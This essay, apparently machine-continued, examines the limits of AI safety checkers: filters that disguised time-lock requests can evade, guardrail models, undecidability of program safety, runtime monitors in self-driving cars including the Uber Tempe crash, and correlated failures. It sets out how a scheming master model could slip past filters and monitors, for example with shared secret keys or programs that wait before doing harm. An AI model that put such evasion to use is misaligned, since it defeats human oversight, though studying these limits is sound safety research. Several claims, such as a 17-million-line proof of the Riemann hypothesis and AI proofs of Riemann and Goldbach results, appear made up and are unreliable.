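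The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that can be locked quickly but take a set amount of computing to open, even with many machines working in parallel. An attacker hides a locked instruction in a request that looks ordinary. The model has time to open the lock and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't, and without opening the lock it cannot tell that the request contains anything unusual. Nobody has proved that these puzzles are secure, but the assumption behind the best-known one has survived decades of use in cryptography.

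The model in this proof was deliberately designed to look for locked instructions. It almost always treats innocent requests as a normal model would, so ordinary testing would not expose it. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. That case shows that such weaknesses can matter, but not how often they do. The theorem is most worrying for a model of unknown origin, whose maker may have planted such a mechanism, and much less worrying for one whose developer is trying to make it safe.

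"Much faster" is also a demanding condition. The formal theorem covers filters whose running time is well below *t*<sup>ε</sup>, where *t* is roughly the model's running time and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the paper does not specify. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would exclude filters that take far fewer than a million steps, but not one that takes a billion, even though that is only a thousandth of the model's time.

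Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, no filter can recognise the disguised requests in a practical amount of time, even one that runs longer than the model. Filters that can rewrite requests as well as reject them face a similar barrier. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* examines the same question for systems that combine filters with safety training.

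None of this applies directly to a probe that reads the master's activations, because the theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. A probe can use computation that the model has already done, including decoding a hidden instruction, which the model must do before it can follow it.

### Answers whose harm nobody can compute

An output filter has more information than an input filter, because it receives both the request and the answer. In the construction above, the model's answer to a disguised request is in plain language, so an output filter could still recognise instructions for making a bomb. Ball and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model.

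For any model whose answers vary enough, there is a second model, about as fast, and a measure of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the first model's. "Efficient" here excludes only the enormous computations that would break the cryptography. This time the lock is in the answer, and opening it would take too long for either the filter or the model. The measure of harm depends on the lock's contents, which stand for the answer's consequences in the world. Neither the filter nor the model can look these up beforehand. Ball and colleagues infer that carrying out an action is sometimes the only way to find out how harmful it is.

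This may well be true of a new drug, but the theorem gives it little support, because it shows only that every filter fails for some definition of harm. That definition is constructed for the proof and need not be one that anybody uses. Bad advice does harm because a person acts on it, and bad code because a computer runs it, and neither has to perform an impossibly long computation first. A shorter lock would make the harm easier to compute, but the proof would then cover only filters that run too briefly to open it.

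The paper acknowledges that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. As an example of harm that is harder to recognise, it gives a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain clients. A filter might well miss this because the discrimination is hard to notice or define, not because of cryptography.

Both theorems also require the requests or answers to vary a great deal, because the attack uses that variation to hide a message. A medical system that may only choose one of ten treatments can hide almost nothing in its answer. Restricting the form of an output is therefore a good defence against this kind of attack, although the system can still choose the wrong treatment.

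### The dilemma for guardrail models

Ball and colleagues direct their argument partly at *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes building a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true but have no goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail, a checker that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems.

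The guardrail would generate plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. Suppose the rule is "do not harm the customer" and an AI agent wants to close a dormant account. If harm means losing money, the risk may be 0.1 percent, but if it includes losing old records, the risk may be 5 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, the guardrail would block the action. The guardrail would also reject questions that rest on contradictory or extremely improbable assumptions, because its probability estimates are unreliable for such questions.

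Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the agent will find it hard to get around. Ball and colleagues object that this leaves little reason to use the untrusted AI. If the guardrail is weaker, their theorems apply. If it is just as capable and costs about as much to run, people could use the trustworthy guardrail system for the work instead of the untrusted AI.

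Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. This weakens one possible answer to the objection, that the guardrail can't replace an agent because it only makes predictions. They even suggest that an agent made this way, with guardrails around it, would be a good starting point for stronger safety guarantees. They come close to accepting the objection on capability.

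The objection is weaker as a claim about running costs. An agent may consider a thousand plans before it finds one that works, while the guardrail has to assess only the plan the agent submits. A trustworthy system that is too slow or expensive to do all the work might still be practical as a checker. Some people will also deploy untrusted agents whatever the alternatives, and Bengio and colleagues propose the guardrail for this situation. The dilemma is a good argument against expecting a small, cheap guardrail to oversee a much more capable system, but it does not show that a capable guardrail would be pointless.

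### Programs and the halting problem

AI agents often produce programs, and a program can do harm long after a checker has approved it. The halting problem limits what a checker can determine about programs. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do.

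*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI safety. If "safe" describes what a system does, no algorithm can decide for every possible system whether it is safe. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so a checker can easily confirm that a program has at most 100 states.

A common reply is that real computers are finite, so a checker could go through everything a given machine might do. Gumbau Mezquita responds that this would cover only one machine at a time, and that no algorithm can establish a safety property for all finite machines. Checking even one machine this way can be infeasible. A program with just 100 bits of memory can have 2<sup>100</sup> states, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. But an engineer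 only needs a guarantee for the machine that will run, and some programs with huge numbers of states have short safety proofs, as in the example of the trolley that brakes before it reaches a wall.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using a second AI as supervisor cannot solve the problem. A weak supervisor examines only part of the master's behaviour, so the master can misbehave elsewhere. A strong supervisor is too general for anyone to certify and would need a supervisor of its own.

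Both halves of this argument overreach if the supervisor checks each output. Such a checker examines each output before it takes effect, so it doesn't have to predict how the master will behave on every input. As for the second half, Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular program is correct. Con-leche, the proof checker that accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, comes with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness. The formal version of the argument also assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself, which a checker doesn't have to do.

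### Why watching can never clear every safe program

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to checkers. In the paper, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook approves a program only if there is finite, machine-checkable evidence that the program obeys the rules. One rule is that the program must never perform a forbidden action, which the paper calls "opening the safe".

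If a program breaks this rule by opening the safe at step 5,000, anyone can confirm it by running the program for 5,000 steps. Running a program can't confirm that it will always comply, because one that has behaved well for a million steps may open the safe at the next. Some programs can be shown to be safe in other ways, such as those that contain no instruction for opening the safe. But no rulebook can approve all the safe programs without also approving some unsafe ones.

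For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then opens the safe. This program is safe exactly when the computation never stops. If a perfect rulebook existed, one could find out whether the computation stops by running it while searching for evidence that the program is safe. Eventually, either the computation would stop or the evidence would turn up. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

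Two other rules in the paper are harder still:

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violator? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

For the second rule, the gatekeeper compares two runs of the program with different secrets. If the first run has published four numbers and the second has published only the first three, the program may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slow. For the third rule, a request that has gone unanswered for a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

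A very short program can have this problem. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, tests whether each is the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is true. People have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so every feasible trial run looks safe, but no gatekeeper can currently certify the program. 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of the conjecture in September 2026, in which the two numbers need not be prime as long as each has an odd number of prime factors, so 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, is allowed.

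A program that nobody can certify today may become certifiable later. The Riemann hypothesis can also be expressed as a search for a counterexample, so nobody could certify a similar program based on it until November 2026, when Claude and Alpöge's proof supplied the missing evidence. More capable AI systems will probably make it possible to certify many more programs, though never all safe ones.

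### The program a rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook does not approve. The rulebook must be sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe program. The constructed program, *q*, searches for evidence that the rulebook approves *q*, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook approved *q*, then *q* would open the safe and the rulebook would be unsound. So the rulebook never approves *q*, the search never succeeds, and *q* is safe because it never opens the safe.

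The program has to contain the rulebook's checking procedure plus some fixed machinery for the search. If the procedure is *n* bits long, the length of *q* is therefore

$$|q| = n + c$$

where *c* is the same for every rulebook. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple rulebooks between 64 and 409 characters long, and the fixed part came to roughly 940 characters. Adding *q* to the rulebook as a special case would not make it complete, because the enlarged rulebook leaves out a new program of the same kind.

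This shows that the gap exists and that a program in it need not be much longer than the rulebook. A gatekeeper loses nothing by rejecting *q*, though, because *q* searches forever and never does anything useful. How much the gap matters depends on how many useful programs a rulebook also leaves out, which the theorem does not address.

### What a time limit changes

In practice, people usually limit how long a program may run. If the limit is *T* steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program in isolation for *T* steps and watching what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can get the right answer sooner for every program, even by reading the code.

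The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Suppose the limit is a million steps and the checker reaches its verdict after 1,000. If the verdict is "safe", the program opens the safe a few steps later, well within the limit. If the verdict is "unsafe", the program stops without doing anything. The checker is wrong either way. To avoid this, it has to take so long that the program runs out of time before it can act on the verdict. For large limits, the checker's running time *t* on this program must satisfy

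$$t \ge \frac{T}{c}$$

where *c* depends on the checker and the computer but not on *T*. So apart from this constant factor, an always-correct checker has to use up the whole time limit on some program.

Pérez-Acle tried this with eight checkers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong at every limit about the programs written to defeat them.

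The paper makes a similar argument about memory. Any checker that is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory must itself use more than *m* − *c* bits, where *c* is a constant that depends on the length of the checker's code.

This bound comes closest to the claim that a general checker can't be simpler than what it checks, but "smaller" here refers to memory, and the other bound is about time. Neither bound implies that the checker must be hard to understand. A checker that runs a program step by step and tests for one forbidden action can be short enough for a person to read in full, even if it needs as much time and memory as the program.

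### How often the problem arises

To test how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost immediately. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a checker that watched the first 8 steps missed 30.2 percent. Watching 16 steps cut this to 2.9 percent, and watching 32 cut it to 0.2 percent. At 128 steps, the checker missed none of the unsafe programs of any length.

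False alarms about secrets were harder to eliminate. However long the checker monitored the programs, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37 percent of those that kept the secret. Every wrongly rejected program that Pérez-Acle examined published the same endless report in both runs, but at different speeds.

Random programs of 24 instructions are a poor guide to what an AI agent writes. The figures show that the problem is rare when nobody is trying to cause it, which is reassuring if the master only makes honest mistakes. But a master that wanted to get past its checker could deliberately write a program that is hard to check. It would need the checker's code to build the exact program in the proof, so keeping that code secret would give some protection. Even without the code, though, a master could write a program that waits a month before doing harm.

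Together, the theorems rule out a checker that handles every possible program, never wrongly accepts or rejects one, and needs much less computing than the programs it judges. A checker could instead take as much time as the master or require a certificate with each program. It could also make occasional mistakes, as learned checkers do, or reject any program it cannot show to be safe.

A checker that rejects doubtful outputs avoids the limits Pérez-Acle proves, which apply only to checkers that must also accept every safe program. This approach helps less against the disguised requests that Ball and colleagues describe, because a fast filter can block those only by also blocking nearly all innocent requests.

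### What a checker has to let through

How many safe programs may a checker reject before it becomes useless? Pérez-Acle answers with what the paper calls an admission theorem. Let *P* be the set of all programs that the checker may allow, and let *O* be the smaller set that it must allow for the system to do its job. The checker does not need to identify either set exactly. It needs only some set *A* that lies between them:

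$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

If a method can always determine whether a program belongs to *A*, the checker can accept exactly the programs in *A*, which include everything it must accept and nothing it shouldn't. The theorem also holds in the other direction, so if no such set exists, no checker can give both guarantees and always reach a verdict. A checker that may never reach a verdict on some programs needs only a slightly weaker method, one that eventually confirms every member of *A* and never confirms anything else.

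Suppose an office wants an AI system to write scripts that summarise spreadsheets, and the scripts must never delete a file. *P* contains every script that never deletes anything, and no checker can recognise all of them. But the scripts the office needs can all be written in a small language with no command for deleting files or starting other programs, so *A* can be the set of scripts in that language. The checker will then reject a harmless script that contains a delete command in a part that never runs, but the office doesn't need such scripts.

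Some existing systems work this way. The Linux operating system, for example, lets people add small programs to its core only if a verifier can prove they are safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.

A checker that accepts only a crude set of safe machines can reject many other safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this on every machine in a simple family, using a checker that accepted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere in their description. The checker never accepted an unsafe machine, but it accepted only 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. Whether this loss is tolerable depends on whether people need any of the rejected machines.

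The theorem is most useful when people know in advance roughly what they want the master to produce, as with spreadsheet scripts. It is much less useful for a general assistant, whose users want it to handle requests nobody anticipated. *O* is then very large and hard to describe, and if it includes every safe program, no suitable set *A* exists.

Changing a rule can sometimes make it easier to check. If a rule requires a program to do something visible, such as sending its plan to an auditor before its first payment, evidence that the program did so confirms compliance, and nothing the program does later can change that. Evidence cannot in general confirm that a program will never make an improper payment. The rule about sending a plan is easier to check because it requires less, and a program can follow it and still make improper payments.

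## Where the checker gets its information about the world

A checker that guards a car has to know where the pedestrians are to apply the rule "do not hit anyone", whereas one that checks a program can read the whole program. If only an AI system can find the pedestrians, the car's checker depends on the kind of component it is supposed to guard against.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as the main obstacle to guarding AI systems with simple components. They divide a world model into two parts. The domain model describes how things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake on a dry road. Engineers can often write this part themselves, and a simple checker can use it. The local model describes the current situation, such as the road layout and the position of every other road user. It has to be built from sensor data, and nobody knows how to build a detailed one for a busy street without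 machine learning.

### A drone inside a fence

Some checkers need so little information that conventional equipment can supply it. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an AI-controlled drone that counts as safe if it stays inside a permitted block of airspace, known as a geofence. A conventional navigation system determines where the drone is, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave.

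Let *v* be the drone's speed towards the boundary, *a* the rate at which it can slow down, *t* the time the override needs to respond, and *e* the largest error in the measured position. The override has to act when the measured distance to the boundary falls to

$$e + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A drone that flies at 20 metres per second, slows by 4 metres per second every second, responds in half a second and measures its position to within 5 metres needs a margin of 65 metres: 5 for position error, 10 for the distance it travels before responding and 50 for stopping. The checker doesn't need information about what the drone is looking for or why it turned. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses this kind of design.

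The local model here consists of just a position and a speed. It can be this small only because someone else keeps the airspace clear. If a helicopter enters the fenced area, the checker has no information about it and will accept a course straight into the helicopter.

A self-driving car has no such protection. Its safety rules can be nearly as short as the drone's, and engineers can verify the software that applies them. But the rules depend on the positions of cyclists, pedestrians and other cars, which come from AI perception. Bloomfield and Rushby do not count the car as reliably guarded, since "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

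### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, outside any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the system had detected and classified her. Radar detected her first, and the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

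| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
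| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors picked her up in good time. The system failed because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change it treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

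The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms and had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to give the system time to confirm the danger or the operator time to take over. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

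Suppose that a separate, fully verified checker had tested the car's plans against the same picture, with the rule that the car must avoid the predicted path of every object. It would have accepted the car's plans for more than four seconds, because no predicted path crossed the car's. At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around the object, which also looked safe. The checker would first have had a reason to object at 1.2 seconds, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from her. If it had braked at once at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber's system allowed, the speed at impact would have been

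$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 18 miles per hour. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the true figure would have been higher. Even so, she would have had a much better chance of surviving. A checker that shared the car's perception could have corrected the decision not to brake, but it could not have recovered the four seconds that the perception system had lost.

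It might have gained some of that time by treating the changing labels as a warning. If the system labels an object as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a vehicle again, it has not identified it reliably, and a short program could slow the car when this happens near its path. This would be less useful if the labels of harmless objects also changed often. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a more elaborate design for automated vehicles, in which one monitor checks the function of the AI perception system and another looks for anomalies. When they detect a risk, the vehicle can reconfigure itself or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

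Several published safety layers for self-driving cars have the same weakness as the imaginary checker. Bloomfield and Rushby list Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field, which aim to keep a car out of dangerous situations, and REDriver, which compares planned routes with Chinese traffic law. All three judge the car's actions using the main system's picture of the road, so they can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from that picture.

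One way to test such a design is to imagine a master built to cause a crash, with full knowledge of the checker. If the master supplies the checker's information about the world, it can leave out a pedestrian. It can also report that a pedestrian is only a plastic bag, if such reports overrule the checker. Letting the master overrule the checker makes safety depend on the master again, though engineers may be tempted to allow it because it reduces false alarms.

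### A separate sensor and the brakes

The most direct remedy is to give the checker its own sensors and one simple response. The car in Tempe had something close to this, because Volvo had fitted it with automatic emergency braking. But Uber had Volvo's system switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. According to the NTSB, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

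Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its emergency braking active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo. But a British research centre recreated the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

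In the simulation, Volvo's system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Much of the benefit therefore came from braking promptly and hard, which slowed the car enough for the woman to walk clear in most variations. The result is good evidence for a separate checker, but not necessarily for one without AI. Volvo's system also had to recognise pedestrians, and some emergency braking systems use machine learning for that.

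Emergency braking also covers only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, many of which are not forward collisions. Tests by the American Automobile Association found existing systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against cars crossing at intersections. A US rule, FMVSS 127, sets a stricter standard and is due to make emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. But braking that meets this standard would not stop a robotaxi from blocking a fire engine, and San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency services.

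A defender of simple checkers could reply that the cause of a danger hardly matters in the last second before a crash, because the car can only brake or swerve. Bloomfield and Rushby take this argument seriously, but someone would still have to show that the checker always detects the danger and picks the right response. Swerving requires much more information than braking, because it is only safe if the space the car would enter is clear.

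A crude checker also affects normal driving. The main system may correctly calculate that it can pass a parked van safely, but it has to take a slower or wider route if it predicts that the emergency system would react. Engineers therefore can't design the two parts in complete isolation, even though the safety argument relies partly on their independence.

Nuclear power stations reduce this problem by adding an intermediate layer. A control system runs the plant, and a limitation system corrects it when it approaches its limits. A shutdown system, which engineers have verified to a very high standard, acts only if both fail. In a car, the main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency system, which detects only an obstruction, would brake hard. A second, more cautious AI system could change lanes earlier to avoid the object. Engineers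 don't have to prove that this middle layer works every time, because it only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

### Better pictures and easier tasks

That middle layer needs its own AI perception if it is to catch errors in the main system's picture of the world. Separate perception would give the car a second chance to detect a pedestrian, though it is uncertain how often both systems would miss the same one. The two pictures will also sometimes disagree about harmless things, and a checker that acts on every disagreement will raise many false alarms. Engineers can merge the pictures instead, but merging can introduce its own errors. Uber's system merged radar, lidar and camera data by a priority scheme, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider a cause of the flickering labels.

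The checker can also use a less detailed model of the world than the master. To predict what happens next, the master has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked car, and even detect where a driver is looking. A checker could treat every object as a solid surrounded by a "safety box" that the car must not enter. Avoiding collisions depends far more on whether an object exists than on what it is, and the University of Illinois' *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* criticises neural networks that combine the two questions.

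This remedy fits the Tempe crash particularly well. The labels kept changing, but the object was always there and moved steadily across the road. A checker that tracked positions and ignored labels would have had no reason to discard the object's history, and could probably have predicted the collision several seconds ahead. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact.

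A checker with a coarse picture of the world will block some safe actions. Suppose the safety box extends one metre from every object, and a car 1.9 metres wide has to pass between two rows of parked cars 3.5 metres apart. The car has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, enough for a careful driver, but the checker would stop it. A smaller box would let the car through but leave less room for a child who steps out between the parked cars. To tell the two situations apart, the checker needs more information about the objects, which makes it more complicated. It is also hard to prove that even this simple perception never misses anything, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge.

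Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) also found that complex perception makes a runtime monitor hard to verify, and they proposed a checker that does no perception. In their design, called certified control, the master must supply evidence that its action is safe, like the certificates that accompany mathematical answers. Chow, Richmond and colleagues describe this evidence as unforgeable, for instance because the sensors protect their readings cryptographically. The master might submit laser readings that cover the lane ahead, each showing that the beam travelled at least 40 metres before it hit anything. The checker would confirm that the readings are genuine and recent and leave no gap wide enough to hide a person. If someone is standing in the lane, the beams that hit that person return too early, and the master can't substitute false readings.

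Having the master collect the evidence keeps the checker small, and if the master's perception is wrong, the evidence will be missing and the checker will reject the action. This works best for facts that a sensor measures directly, such as whether a space is empty. Laser readings cannot show that a person on the pavement will stay there. Dirt or heavy rain may also prevent the master from collecting enough evidence, even when the road is clear.

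Sometimes the best way to simplify the checker is to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own fenced track, where it would not need sophisticated perception. Reducing speed is a less drastic change. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it lowered its top speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needed less than a third of the distance to stop, and a checker could wait longer before deciding whether an object was a threat. Uber also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed.

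Another option is several simple checkers, each for a narrow set of conditions. In slow traffic, forward radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, the checker could use cameras and conventional software to look further ahead, and respond by adjusting the speed. Something must then recognise which conditions apply, which is also a perception task, though probably an easier one. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a monitor for perception errors, assumes that a separate monitor already detects when the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

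### Braking for nothing

Most of these remedies make the checker more cautious, so their value depends on how many false alarms they cause. Suppose a checker makes ten decisions a second and wrongly applies the brakes once in a million decisions. It would then cause an unnecessary emergency stop about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 360 of these stops daily.

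A needless stop can also cause an accident. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. A car's risk therefore depends on other vehicles as well as its own behaviour, though these figures don't establish that sudden braking caused the collisions.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* measures both how much a monitor improves safety and how much it reduces availability, because every unnecessary intervention takes the perception system out of use. This reduction is hard to measure on real roads. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. The checker may have prevented a crash or reacted to a shadow. The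 record of Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets away from the ground, has the same ambiguity.

Researchers can partly get around this in simulation. They record what happens without the checker, then replay the same situation with it on. The comparison gives a clear answer for each simulated case, but the simulated pedestrians and sensor faults have to resemble real ones. In a large US field trial of systems that only warn the driver, researchers used video and vehicle data to sort the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and correct silences.

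Engineers can also look for signs that the information is wrong before anyone gets hurt. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which track whether the assumptions behind a safety argument hold in practice. For instance, if cars are supposed to stay a metre away from pedestrians, frequent violations by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty, while violations across the fleet suggest a design fault. The indicator still depends on an accurate distance measurement, so it should not rely only on the perception system that may be at fault.

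### The same words from different people

A checker for a language model can read every word of the request and the answer, but whether the answer is acceptable often depends on facts that are not in the text. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a user who asks a model to rewrite a passage. The user may be a non-native speaker who wants better English or someone committing plagiarism, and the checker may have no way to tell which.

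Suppose that 100 people submit the same kind of essay with the same request, and that 30 of them are cheating. If nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups, the checker can accept everyone and miss 30 cases, or reject everyone and raise 70 false alarms. In general, if a share *p* of indistinguishable requests is improper, every checker that reads only the text has an expected error rate of at least

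$$\min(p,\ 1-p)$$

When the text contains no evidence of a fact, a more intelligent checker would do no better, and neither would an experienced teacher who saw only the text. In practice the text often contains clues, such as a pasted assignment sheet, and a capable model will notice more of them than a simple filter.

The missing facts may concern the user, the purpose or the consequences:

| Text the checker reads | Fact it lacks | Why the fact matters |
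|---|---|---|
| The dose at which a painkiller becomes dangerous | Who is asking | A nurse may need the figure to protect a patient, while a person in crisis may use it for self-harm |
| A polished version of an essay | What the essay is for | Editing may be welcome in a job application and forbidden in an exam |
| Advice to stop taking a medicine | What will happen next | The advice may be harmless if a doctor reviews it first and dangerous if the patient acts on it tonight |

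Bloomfield and Rushby use the philosopher Karl Popper's division of the world into physical objects, mental states and human creations to explain why the facts a checker needs are hard to obtain. Cameras and lidar detect physical objects, but no sensor detects an intention to cheat. Most conversations are about what people think and intend, or about human creations such as laws and exam rules.

Sometimes the checker lacks even the original input. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, can add phrases that nobody spoke, which in medical records could produce an incorrect list of prescribed drugs. A checker that reads only the transcript may miss the error because the list looks plausible. To catch it, the checker needs either an independent prescription record or the recording, and using the recording probably requires another speech recognition system.

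Checking for discrimination raises a similar difficulty. A bank may remove race from the data that an AI system uses to assess loans, but the system may still infer it from a postcode. A checker without data on race cannot easily tell whether the decisions are biased, and may need machine learning of its own to estimate each applicant's race. If race is one of the inputs, a much simpler checker can run the same application again with a different race and compare the decisions. This check doesn't require the applicant's actual race, but it will miss bias based on the postcode.

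The remedies for text have much the same drawbacks as those for cars. A crude rule against rewriting essays would stop some plagiarism but also block every honest learner. The checker could ask users who they are and what they want, but users can lie, and the master and the checker would then rely on the same false statement. A hospital login that confirms the user is a nurse would be better evidence, like a protected sensor reading. But the service would have to collect more information about its users, and even a genuine nurse may have a bad purpose.

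Narrowing the system's task often helps the checker most. Khanmigo, a teaching assistant built on a language model, has mechanisms to detect plagiarism and other misuse. Its developers know that it is for education, so they can set rules that would be unreasonable in a general chatbot. A medical advice service doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its checker can reject them without working out who is asking. The company that trains a general-purpose model can't know every application's purpose in advance, so Bloomfield and Rushby want such companies to provide interfaces that let application builders attach their own checkers.

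## Whether the checker and the master fail on the same cases

A checker that has all the information it needs can still go wrong on the same cases as the master. Suppose an AI system gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 cases, and a separately built checker misjudges one answer in 1,000. As with two processors in lockstep, the rate at which wrong answers get through is the master's failure rate multiplied by *c*, the chance that the checker also fails once the master has failed. The result is one in a million cases only if *c* is as low as the checker's overall failure rate. If the cases the master gets wrong are unusually hard and *c* is one in ten, a wrong answer gets through once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times more often.

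Multiplying the two failure rates is attractive because it would save so much testing. Showing directly that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million tests without a failure, a thousand times as many as showing that it fails less than once in 1,000.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Some engineers hoped to get this benefit for software through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. They calculated reliability by assuming that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By then, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

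Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, test fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

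The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the failure rate of program *i* and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no program fails and that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post about the experiment, puts the expected number at 127 inputs in the million. The actual number was 1,255:

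| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

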